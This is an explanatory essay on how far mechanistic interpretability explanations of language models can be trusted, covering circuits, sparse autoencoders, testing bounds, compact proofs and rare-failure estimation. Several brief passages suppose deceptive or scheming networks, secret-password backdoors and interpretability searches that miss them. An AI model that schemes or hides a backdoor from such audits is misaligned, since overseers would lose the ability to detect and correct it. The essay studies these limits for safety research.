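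They then looked at what the counting heads do on a wider range of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in git diffs, which record changes to computer code, they attended to a pair of at signs (@@) instead. The pair separates parts of a diff, so it may be a sensible place to start counting. The researchers expected the same pair to draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break in ordinary prose, and it did. When they inserted it into a prompt where the network had given a line break a probability of 0.79, keeping the line the same length, the network no longer predicted the break properly.

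To test how specific this effect was, the researchers inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely continuation. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

This prediction about unusual inputs would have been hard to guess, but it didn't follow from the explanation of wrapped prose alone. The researchers first had to observe the same heads on code, and then applied what they saw to prose. So one practical way to look for a mechanism's limits is to check what else its known parts do. The experiment doesn't show how often this would find the failures that matter, since it covered one narrow skill and the researchers tried the 180 pairs in a single prompt.

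### Features depend on the data used to find them

Researchers' tools can also limit an explanation's range. *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) compared sparse autoencoders trained on chat transcripts with others trained on web text, using the same chatbot. Earlier work had shown that a pattern of activation called the refusal direction strongly influences whether a network refuses. Only the autoencoders trained on chat transcripts could rebuild the chatbot's refusal direction from a few understandable dictionary entries, because training on web text had left the others without good entries for refusal.

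Lee and colleagues cite this as a case in which a refusal feature found on chat data failed to generalize to web text. The chatbot and its refusal direction were the same throughout, so the failure was in the dictionaries. An autoencoder may never learn an entry for a pattern that is rarely active in its training text, because the pattern contributes little to the reconstruction error. Someone checking a network for dangerous features could therefore search the whole dictionary and find none, even though the network has one.

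The choice of text can also prevent a method from separating two features. Joshi and colleagues discuss a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If topic and sentiment always change together in those pairs, the autoencoder can't recover them separately. An entry that appears to track sentiment might then respond to topic on new text.

More varied data should help with both problems, but it won't make the dictionary of features unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. In one large test on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared. An explanation in terms of features should therefore specify the data used to learn them, and it is more credible if it still holds with a different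 dictionary.

### Stating the limits

Li and colleagues call for something like engineering tolerances, which specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind and the hypotheses they can't yet tell apart. If an explanation will be used for prediction, researchers should also report the network version and inputs they tested it on, and any known reason the explanation would fail.

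For the line-breaking mechanism, a statement of the conditions under which the explanation holds might begin with Claude 3.5 Haiku's ability to wrap prose at widths of 15 to 150 characters after seeing a couple of lines. It would include the fact that some character pairs can disrupt the wrapping by interfering with the counting heads, and that pairs common in code are the most likely to do so. It would also list what Gurnee and colleagues did not study, including documents with varying line widths and how the network handles uncertainty about its count.

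This statement could help someone decide what to test before relying on the network. For an untried pair of characters, they could measure how much it diverts the heads' attention and estimate the risk from that. The estimate would still be wrong if a component outside the known mechanism affected line breaks on unfamiliar text.

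## How complete must an explanation be?

Anyone who relies on the line-breaking mechanism assumes that the rest of the network won't interfere, but the explanation leaves most of the network out. Every usable explanation omits something, and whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for.

### Relevant details

The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that a good mechanistic explanation describes all the components relevant to the phenomenon and only those. He contrasts this with a sketch, which leaves out crucial details or hides them behind filler terms. Words like "activates" and "processes" can be filler terms if they name a step without describing it, and so can "refusal feature". If researchers chose that name because the feature makes a chatbot refuse, then "the refusal feature made it refuse" sounds complete but leaves out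 which requests will activate the feature.

Critics say Craver's norm implies that more details are always better, which would be an odd standard because scientists routinely leave out most of what they know. Craver denies that it implies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

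Craver and David Kaplan published a fuller reply in 2020 (discussed by Kohár and Krickel in *Compare and Contrast*, 2020). Craver and Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the phenomenon, which they treat as a contrast. For example, the touch receptors help explain why the roundworm backed up rather than staying still, but to explain why it backed up rather than moving forward, we need to know how the signal reached one set of motor neurons and not another. Similarly, the components that make a chatbot refuse rather than comply may not be the ones that make it refuse curtly rather than politely.

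Kohár and Krickel think this reply needs modifying, partly because it could multiply the number of mechanisms. They also discuss a "vertical" version of the original charge, which is that even if adding irrelevant neurons doesn't improve the explanation of the worm, it might always help to add the ion channels inside the relevant ones, then the proteins inside the channels, and so on down. They think the mechanists can answer this.

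Explanations of a neural network can go no lower than the weights and the arithmetic done with them. Anyone with access to the weights has a complete description at that level, but it is nearly useless to a human reader because it is as complex as the network itself. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, warns of the same problem with models of the brain, which may be as complex as what they were supposed to explain unless they are simplified.

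Leaving out a detail can also make an explanation more informative. In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, the philosopher Darren Bradley compares "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" with "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". The second statement has less detail in its if-clause, so it covers more cases and is logically stronger. Similarly, "the chatbot refuses requests about weapons" is a stronger claim than "the chatbot refuses requests about weapons in English". A researcher who drops the words "in English" is therefore claiming that the language makes no difference. That may be harmless when everyone writes in English, but it is also a prediction about off-distribution requests in other languages, and it could easily be wrong.

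In 2015, the philosopher Tudor Baetu proposed testing whether an explanation has left out something relevant by building a mathematical simulation from only the parts, activities and organization in the explanation. If the simulation doesn't produce the phenomenon, something is missing. Researchers can test a neural network more directly by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the behavior survives. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behavior on the inputs tested, though the network might still have other ways to produce it.

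### Explaining a behavior and ruling it out

One sufficient mechanism can explain why a chatbot helped somebody build a weapon, but predicting that it will never do so requires ruling out every route to that behavior, including routes the chatbot has never taken. Similarly, finding the broken window is enough to explain how a burglar got into a house, but promising that no burglar will ever get in requires checking all the other windows, the doors and the roof.

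By Craver and Kaplan's standard, if the phenomenon to be explained is that a chatbot never helps with weapons, rather than helping occasionally, then any component that could affect whether it helps on any input is relevant. A complete explanation of "never" might therefore have to cover nearly the whole network, even though a short explanation of one refusal may be complete.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much more work exclusion takes. They studied a task in which a network reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They patched activations from another prompt into a set of attention heads, and counted the set as sufficient if the answer changed accordingly often enough. One successful pair is enough to show that some pair of heads is sufficient. But GPT-2 small,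 an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 heads, so showing that no single head or pair is sufficient means ruling out 144 heads and 10,296 pairs. They did this and found that GPT-2 small needs three heads. In each of five other networks with the same architecture, exactly one pair was sufficient. All six networks were at least 98.9% accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference.

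They also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let α be the acceptable risk of asserting the claim when it is false. Let *D*\* be the average amount of information that each trial provides for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. Then the expected number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / *D*\*

If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can distinguish the mechanisms. This can happen when an experiment fails to record a single part of the system. In one network of four units, He and colleagues showed that if one unit went unrecorded, mechanisms that differed greatly in how integrated they were could produce exactly the same data. Intervening on hidden units can sometimes distinguish such mechanisms.

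They used this theory to certify 220 of 223 claims about circuits in networks with up to 7.6 billion parameters. This is impressive progress for claims about which heads carry out a task, but each certificate applies to the interventions and prompts in the experiment. Even if a set of heads is sufficient to recall a fact on those prompts, the network may have other ways to produce the same answer on other prompts.

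Showing that each part of a network is harmless doesn't show that the whole network is. The Alignment Research Center tries to predict networks' behavior from their weights. Its overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes someone who reasons that a single neuron can't be deceptive and so checks a network one neuron at a time. They would find no deception even in a deceptive network, because deception depends on how the parts interact.

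### What testing alone can guarantee

Mechanistic understanding has to compete with simply running the network many times. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of inputs and testers draw *n* inputs at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

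The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. (The formula from He and colleagues gives the same answer, since *D*\* is close to *p* when one is trying to distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails at rate *p*.)

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. After a million, it is three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a billion daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

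The bound holds only for inputs from the distribution that the testers sampled. A million successful trials in English give no bound for Welsh, or for a situation in which the network has a real opportunity to do harm.

A partial explanation doesn't automatically give a better bound than testing. Suppose an explanation proves that a network can't fail on 99% of inputs but doesn't cover the remaining 1%. The failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and testers could have reached about the same bound with 300 successful trials. The explanation is much more useful if it also identifies which inputs it doesn't cover. Testers could then draw all 300 trials from those inputs, and if none failed, the overall bound would fall to 0.01%. Ordinary testing would need 30,000 trials for that. But off distribution, the uncovered inputs may no longer be rare.

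### How much current methods leave unexplained

For large networks, current explanations cover far less than 99%. The part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct may be small and still strongly affect the network's behavior. In GPT-4, removing this part did as much damage as cutting training compute by 90%. A search for dangerous features that covers only the autoencoder's dictionary misses any computation that relies on what the autoencoder leaves out.

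In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output as a network processes a particular prompt. The researchers judged the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains the response to only one prompt, so even when a graph is satisfying, the network may have other routes to the same response.

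Different methods can also give different accounts of the same behavior. Michael Hanna and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small recognizes that one number is greater than another. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later applied attribution graphs to the same task in the same network in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It found relevant features, including some that track whether a number is odd or even, but its account differed in some respects from the earlier one. At least one of the two accounts is probably incomplete, even though the task is simple and the network is small and old. Gaps like these help explain why Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, argues against relying on interpretability to catch dangerous systems.

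### Proofs that use an explanation

Some researchers try to turn whatever understanding they have into a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head gives every number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

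The researchers wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Each proof consists of a program that calculates the figure from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the figure can't exceed the true accuracy. They use their understanding of the mechanism to choose the program's shortcuts. If they have misunderstood the mechanism, the figure will be too low to be useful, but it will still be a valid lower bound.

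Without any understanding of the network, the researchers can find its exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. The accuracy is 99.92% on average, and the calculation takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Because the network's computation splits into separate paths, they can instead check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. This proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. More shortcuts reduced the proof to 2²¹ operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing.

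The guarantee falls because, to prove it, the researchers have to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, rather than setting them to zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Worst-case bounds get looser as unexplained parts accumulate. For example, an output might depend on 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total around 1. If we know only the size of each error, we have to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the matrices that determine how much attention each number gets. A simple approximation of the matrices' product was quite accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than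 the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. This would be a serious problem in a large network, where errors could build up over dozens of layers.

Compact proofs are more promising as a way to grade explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, proofs of similar length tended to give tighter bounds for networks that matched the simplified account more closely.

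The method has not scaled far as a source of guarantees. Later proofs cover networks trained on group operations, but those networks are also tiny. Nobody seems to have produced a compact proof for a chatbot. Even a guarantee of 95% accuracy would allow one failure in twenty.

### Estimating rare failures

Researchers can instead aim for a good estimate rather than a proof. They can then treat unexplained errors as random until they find a reason not to, instead of assuming that the errors add up in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center has pursued this idea, mainly to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests.

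Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried it on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew input tokens at random from fixed distributions, such as one made up of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a network would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have returned zero.

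"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two approaches. Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them heavily, and then corrects for how unlikely they were. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. In its main version, researchers collect activations from just before the output, split each one into two uncorrelated parts, and recombine parts from different inputs. From *n* real activations they get *n*² artificial ones, and they count how many of these would produce the rare output. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

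Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling requires finding an input that triggers the behavior, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles the input so that nobody can feasibly find one that produces a particular hash. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A secret password that triggers bad behavior would be similarly hard to find.

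The method could in principle help with off-distribution behavior by turning a question about unfamiliar inputs into one about rare inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every input the network might encounter in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the network would do something catastrophic. This would also require defining catastrophe so strictly that the network couldn't meet the definition by accident. Their experiments were much simpler, since the behaviors were single tokens and they drew each input token independently of the others.

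Almost two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026) still used one-, two- and four-layer transformers in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might take nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target output and makes slightly varied copies of them. When they counted overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer networks and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating might well be the better kind of error in a safety audit, since an estimate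 of zero for a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

These methods still begin by running the network on sample inputs. The Alignment Research Center now wants to avoid this. Its overview describes "mechanistic estimates", which must never assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose we want to know how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 of them and 520 do, a sampling estimate is 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely, and that the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for another. The 1,000 results then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the overall estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. This estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption is false. The Center thinks that in such cases there is some structure behind the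 failure, which researchers could find and add to the estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) has the best result so far. Its algorithm uses the weights of an MLP and a known distribution of random inputs, and never runs the network on an input. It approximates the mean and spread of the activations in each layer, and some of the ways they depart from a bell curve, from those in the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was even larger for rare outputs. Sampling with *N* inputs is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/*N*. With a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred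 times smaller than 1/*N*, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The algorithm works because activations in a random network stay close to a bell curve. Training can make particular departures from that curve important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. As of 2026, the Center was still trying to extend the method to trained networks. Its executive director, Paul Christiano, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet derive from GPT-5.6's mechanism how often it will solve math problems drawn from a simple distribution, so one has to run it and count. Christiano thinks it very likely that such behavior has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations is not much harder than training the networks. He puts the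 chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

An explanation for this purpose doesn't have to make sense to people. *Competing with sampling*, an earlier statement of the program, allows that it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, since an algorithm would use it. But the explanation would still have to include the right things. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming may contribute nothing to a network's performance in training. A search for whatever explains good performance could therefore miss it, while a search that tried to explain everything the network does would waste most of its effort on irrelevant quirks.

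Inspecting a finished network can also provide only limited guarantees, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get around this by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

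## Which parts of a network belong to the mechanism?

An explanation can include everything relevant only if researchers can tell what is relevant. Observing which parts become active isn't enough, because some activity merely accompanies the mechanism. Craver gives the example of someone solving a puzzle in a brain scanner. Blood flow to parts of the brain increases, but preventing the increase would not stop the person from solving the puzzle. Probes on neural networks have the same weakness, because they can also detect activity that isn't part of the mechanism.

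### Mutual manipulability

In 2007 Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. It involves a whole that does something, such as a roundworm backing up, and a part that does something, such as the worm's ALML neuron firing. As Craver and colleagues restate the test, the part's activity is relevant to the whole's behavior if:

- the part belongs to the whole,
- some change to the part's activity changes the whole's behavior, and
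- some change to the whole's behavior changes the part's activity.

The changes have to work "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". The ALML neuron passes the test because the worm doesn't back up when researchers disable the neuron, and the neuron fires when they make the worm back up by touching its head. Blood flow passes only half the test, because starting the puzzle changes blood flow but changing blood flow doesn't affect the puzzle-solving.

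### Fat-handed interventions

Craver relied on Woodward's notion of an intervention, on which a change to X may affect Y only through X. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to learn how its parts respond. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The folding consists of what these cells do, so the touch affects the folding and the cells at once, rather than affecting the cells through the folding.

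Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it affects its target by more than one path. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, 2020) gives the example of an amplifier with two transistors in series, whose total gain is the sum of the two transistors' gains. Changing the total requires changing at least one transistor's gain, but the transistors' gains can change without changing the total if one goes up by as much as the other goes down. A transformer's preference for one word over another is also a sum of contributions from its components, leaving aside a rescaling step, so the same problem arises there.

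If the objection is right, Craver's account implies either that no part is ever relevant to a whole or that wholes and their parts cause each other. Most mechanists accept neither conclusion. Baumgartner and Gebharter respond by allowing fat-handed interventions but requiring that every intervention on the whole also change at least one of the proposed parts. If researchers keep looking for an exception and never find one, the best explanation is that the whole's behavior consists of what those parts do. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, instead looks for causal relations between a part and particular temporal stages of the whole's behavior.

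### Three matched experiments

In 2021 Craver and colleagues revised the account. They now treat a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, so researchers never have to intervene on the whole. They intervene on the input or on a stage in between. Three experiments together are enough to show that a part is relevant:

| Experiment | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the input, inhibit the part, and check the output | Touch the head with the ALML neuron disabled | Run a prompt with the component ablated |
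| Stimulate the part and check the output | Send current into the neuron | Patch in an activation from another prompt, or strengthen a feature by hand (steering) |
| Supply the input and record both the part and the output | Touch the head and record the neuron | Run a prompt and record the activations |

The activity that researchers produce or prevent in one experiment must also be of the same kind as the activity they record in another, and in an overlapping range. For example, brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing never makes it fire fast enough to kill it. If a touch produces bursts of firing and a researcher injects a steady 80 spikes per second, the two differ in kind, even though both could be called "activation."

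If a part passes, the input affects it and it affects the output, so it lies causally between the two. Craver and his co-authors think this position makes a part relevant, and that the experiments are only evidence of it. They acknowledge that the experiments miss some relevant parts. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect, because the other makes up for it. A bicycle is useless without its bottom bracket, which holds the axle that the pedals turn, but pedaling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating it doesn't make the bicycle move.

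### Ruling parts out

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revision turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, although Craver meant to describe a relation different from causation. The objection matters little for predicting what a network will do, since for that we mainly need to know what affects the output.

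Their second objection is that the three experiments can show that a part is relevant but never that it is irrelevant. Blood flow and a kidney both fail the inhibition experiment, so failing it doesn't rule a part out. This objection is more serious for prediction, because researchers have to rule parts out to predict that a chatbot will never do something.

They also argue that a part can pass all three experiments without ever carrying the input's influence to the output. Applied to a chatbot, their counterexample might go as follows. Requests about weapons always activate component B, while component A works differently in each language:

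- In English, A is always active, and the chatbot refuses only when A and B are both active. Ablating A therefore stops the refusals.
- In French, activating A by hand produces a refusal, but requests about weapons don't activate it.
- In German, requests about weapons activate A, but only B affects whether the chatbot refuses.

A researcher who ablated A in English, stimulated it in French and recorded it in German would conclude that A belongs to the refusal mechanism. But requests don't cause refusals through A in any language. Baumgartner and Casini point to a standard remedy of keeping the background conditions fixed, blocking the other path, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. This is often impractical in an animal but fairly easy in a network, where researchers can repeat every experiment on the same prompt.

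Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they call No De-Coupling. On this theory, a part is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of parts such that anything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set. This must remain true however many more causes researchers discover. Researchers can exclude parts this way, but only provisionally, because the next cause they discover might be an exception. Any new input to a network could be such a cause, so an unfamiliar input could overturn a verdict based on familiar ones.

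### A circuit that passes

One of the best-studied circuits carries out the task that He, Wu and colleagues used to compare six networks. Given text saying that Mary and John went to a shop and that "John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads of seven types. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Researchers were still testing new methods on this task in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

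Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), pass this information to the end of the sentence. There, three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. Wang and colleagues measured the result by the logit difference, the logarithm of how many times more probability the network assigns to "Mary" than to "John". It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the network assigned the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

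All three experiments suggest that the S-inhibition heads belong to the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues recorded the heads at the end of the sentence, they gave an average of 51% of their attention to the second "John". They mainly passed on the position of the first "John", which steers the name movers' attention away from it. To inhibit the heads, the researchers replaced their signal to the name movers with one from sentences containing three unrelated names. The name movers then gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell.

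In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in effect did the stimulation experiment. They found a single direction in the residual stream, just after the S-inhibition heads, that carries the position signal. They then patched in its value from the same sentence with "Mary and John" changed to "John and Mary", which steered the name movers away from "Mary". With the patch, the network ranked "John" above "Mary" in 74.8% of cases. The match was also good, because the network itself produces both values of the signal when it processes sentences of this kind.

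### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although these heads write the answer and so should have passed even more easily. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers labeled the eight most influential "backup name movers". Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The rest had been doing other things, such as copying both names equally.

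*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this self-repair. Two heads normally suppress the name that the name movers promote, perhaps to keep the network from being overconfident. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads suppress the name less, which accounts for 39% of the recovery. Some other heads begin to contribute only after the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also happens on ordinary text, in networks of various sizes and families, though it is usually incomplete.

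This resembles the kidney problem, except that both kidneys work all the time, while many backup heads do little until the name movers fail. An explanation of the network's usual answers could reasonably leave those heads out, but predicting its answers to unfamiliar prompts requires including them, because an unfamiliar prompt might disable the name movers just as an ablation does.

Researchers have to ablate components in combination to find backups. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if their circuit was complete, removing any set of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole network equally. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million such sets, so they tested a sample. Removing random sets, or all heads of one type, had similar effects on the circuit and the network. But when they searched for the sets where the two differed most, they found differences as large as 3.09, or 87%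 of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, and the researchers couldn't easily interpret the sets that showed this.

Ablation can also miss parts that contribute the same thing on every prompt. Replacing such a part's output with its average changes nothing, even though setting it to zero may break the network. For this reason, Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so averages from those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and the heads that supply it would have seemed less important than they are.

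### The patching illusion

Patching can make an irrelevant part look relevant. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues ran an automatic search there for the same position signal and found a direction that seemed to carry it. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increased it.

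A small network shows how this can happen. It has three hidden units, which take the values (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is dormant because its value is 0 on every input. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

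The input 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Now suppose that a researcher patches from the second state into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units. The states differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had patched the unit that carries the input. The patch used a difference that the output ignores to switch on a unit that is normally off. (Makelov and colleagues concede that in so small a network the labels depend on the choice of coordinates. In a real transformer, relabeling the directions this way would mean mixing different components.)

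This can easily happen in the layer 8 MLP, because at least three quarters of the dimensions of its internal activations have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they did the equivalent for the direction in the residual stream, the effect hardly changed. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, they also found a direction in the MLP with a stronger effect than the original, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned to carry the signal.

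The illusion is a failure of matching, because the patch puts the network into a state it doesn't reach on its own. The mismatch is easy to miss because the value the researcher patches in along the chosen direction comes from a real run. In the small network, the mismatch appears only in the second unit, which is 2 after the patch and 0 on every real input. Researchers therefore need to compare the whole state, and not only the part they changed, with the states the network normally reaches.

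*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such mismatches are common. Suppose that a network's normal states fill a disc of radius *r*. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from its center. The researchers also found abnormal states in practice with three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders. They note that some experimenters multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

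An abnormal state can be harmless if what is abnormal about it doesn't affect later layers, and Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An abnormal state may not matter if the claim is only that steering a feature makes a chatbot refuse, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the chatbot uses this feature when it refuses on its own. As a partial remedy, they penalize abnormal states while searching for the direction to patch. In a network with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the difference between patched and normal states without making the patches less accurate.

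### Relevance under other conditions

Craver's original test applies only in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, and the three matched experiments provide evidence only about the conditions in which researchers run them. A part may be relevant to a network's behavior in distribution but not off distribution, or vice versa, and ablating it can have quite different effects in the two cases.

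Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict how the network would handle unfamiliar sentences. Because the network finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated, for example when "Mary had a good day" comes between the shopping trip and John's gift. The network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of such sentences, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

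This was a success, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Knowing the circuit also didn't let them predict how large the effect would be. If the network only discarded repeated names, it would have had no name left to output, yet it still gave the right one a higher probability about three quarters of the time. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This never happened in the sentences used to find the circuit, and the researchers did not work out what effect it has.

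Dormant directions pose a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if the values it takes on a given distribution of inputs make almost no difference to the output, although other values would. Researchers are right to leave such a direction out of an explanation of behavior on that distribution, but other kinds of input might produce values that do affect the output. The patching experiments don't show whether any real text would produce such values in the MLP in layer 8. They do show that the pathway exists, which gives someone predicting off-distribution behavior a reason to look for inputs that activate it.

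## Do parts that cause a behavior predict it better than parts that accompany it?

Anyone who wants to predict a network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs has to decide which of its parts to watch. Ablation and patching are meant to find parts that cause the behavior, while probes and attention patterns may also pick up parts that merely accompany it. The causes seem more reliable, because a part that is merely active whenever a chatbot refuses might stop being active when the requests change, while a part that produces the refusals should matter for as long as the chatbot refuses in the same way.

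Two experiments seem at first to disagree on this question. In one, causal features best predicted a chatbot's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. In the other, researchers used attention heads to correctly predict which rule a network would follow off distribution, even though those heads often worked against that rule.

### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each answer from Meta's chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct, without looking up the right answer. They assumed that a network that consistently gets a kind of question right uses a systematic mechanism to do so, and that an answer it reaches in another way is therefore more likely to be wrong.

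One of their tasks was the one about Mary and John. To solve it, the network has to determine whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. Huang and colleagues call an intermediate result like this a causal variable. To find where the network stores it, they used distributed alignment search. This automatic method looks for directions in the activations along which patching changes the answer as expected. For example, if the answer to a prompt about Anna and Tom is "Tom", patching in the value "first" should change it to "Anna". The search used only familiar prompts that the network had answered correctly.

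Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these directions to check the answer to a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt is about the poets Li Bai and Du Fu, and the network answers "Li Bai", the first name. The researchers save the activations along the chosen directions and patch them into *k* familiar prompts. If the network now gives the first name on those prompts too, its answer about the poets probably came from the known mechanism, and they predict that it is correct. In one version, the score is simply a proportion:

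score = (familiar prompts on which the patched answer agrees) / *k*

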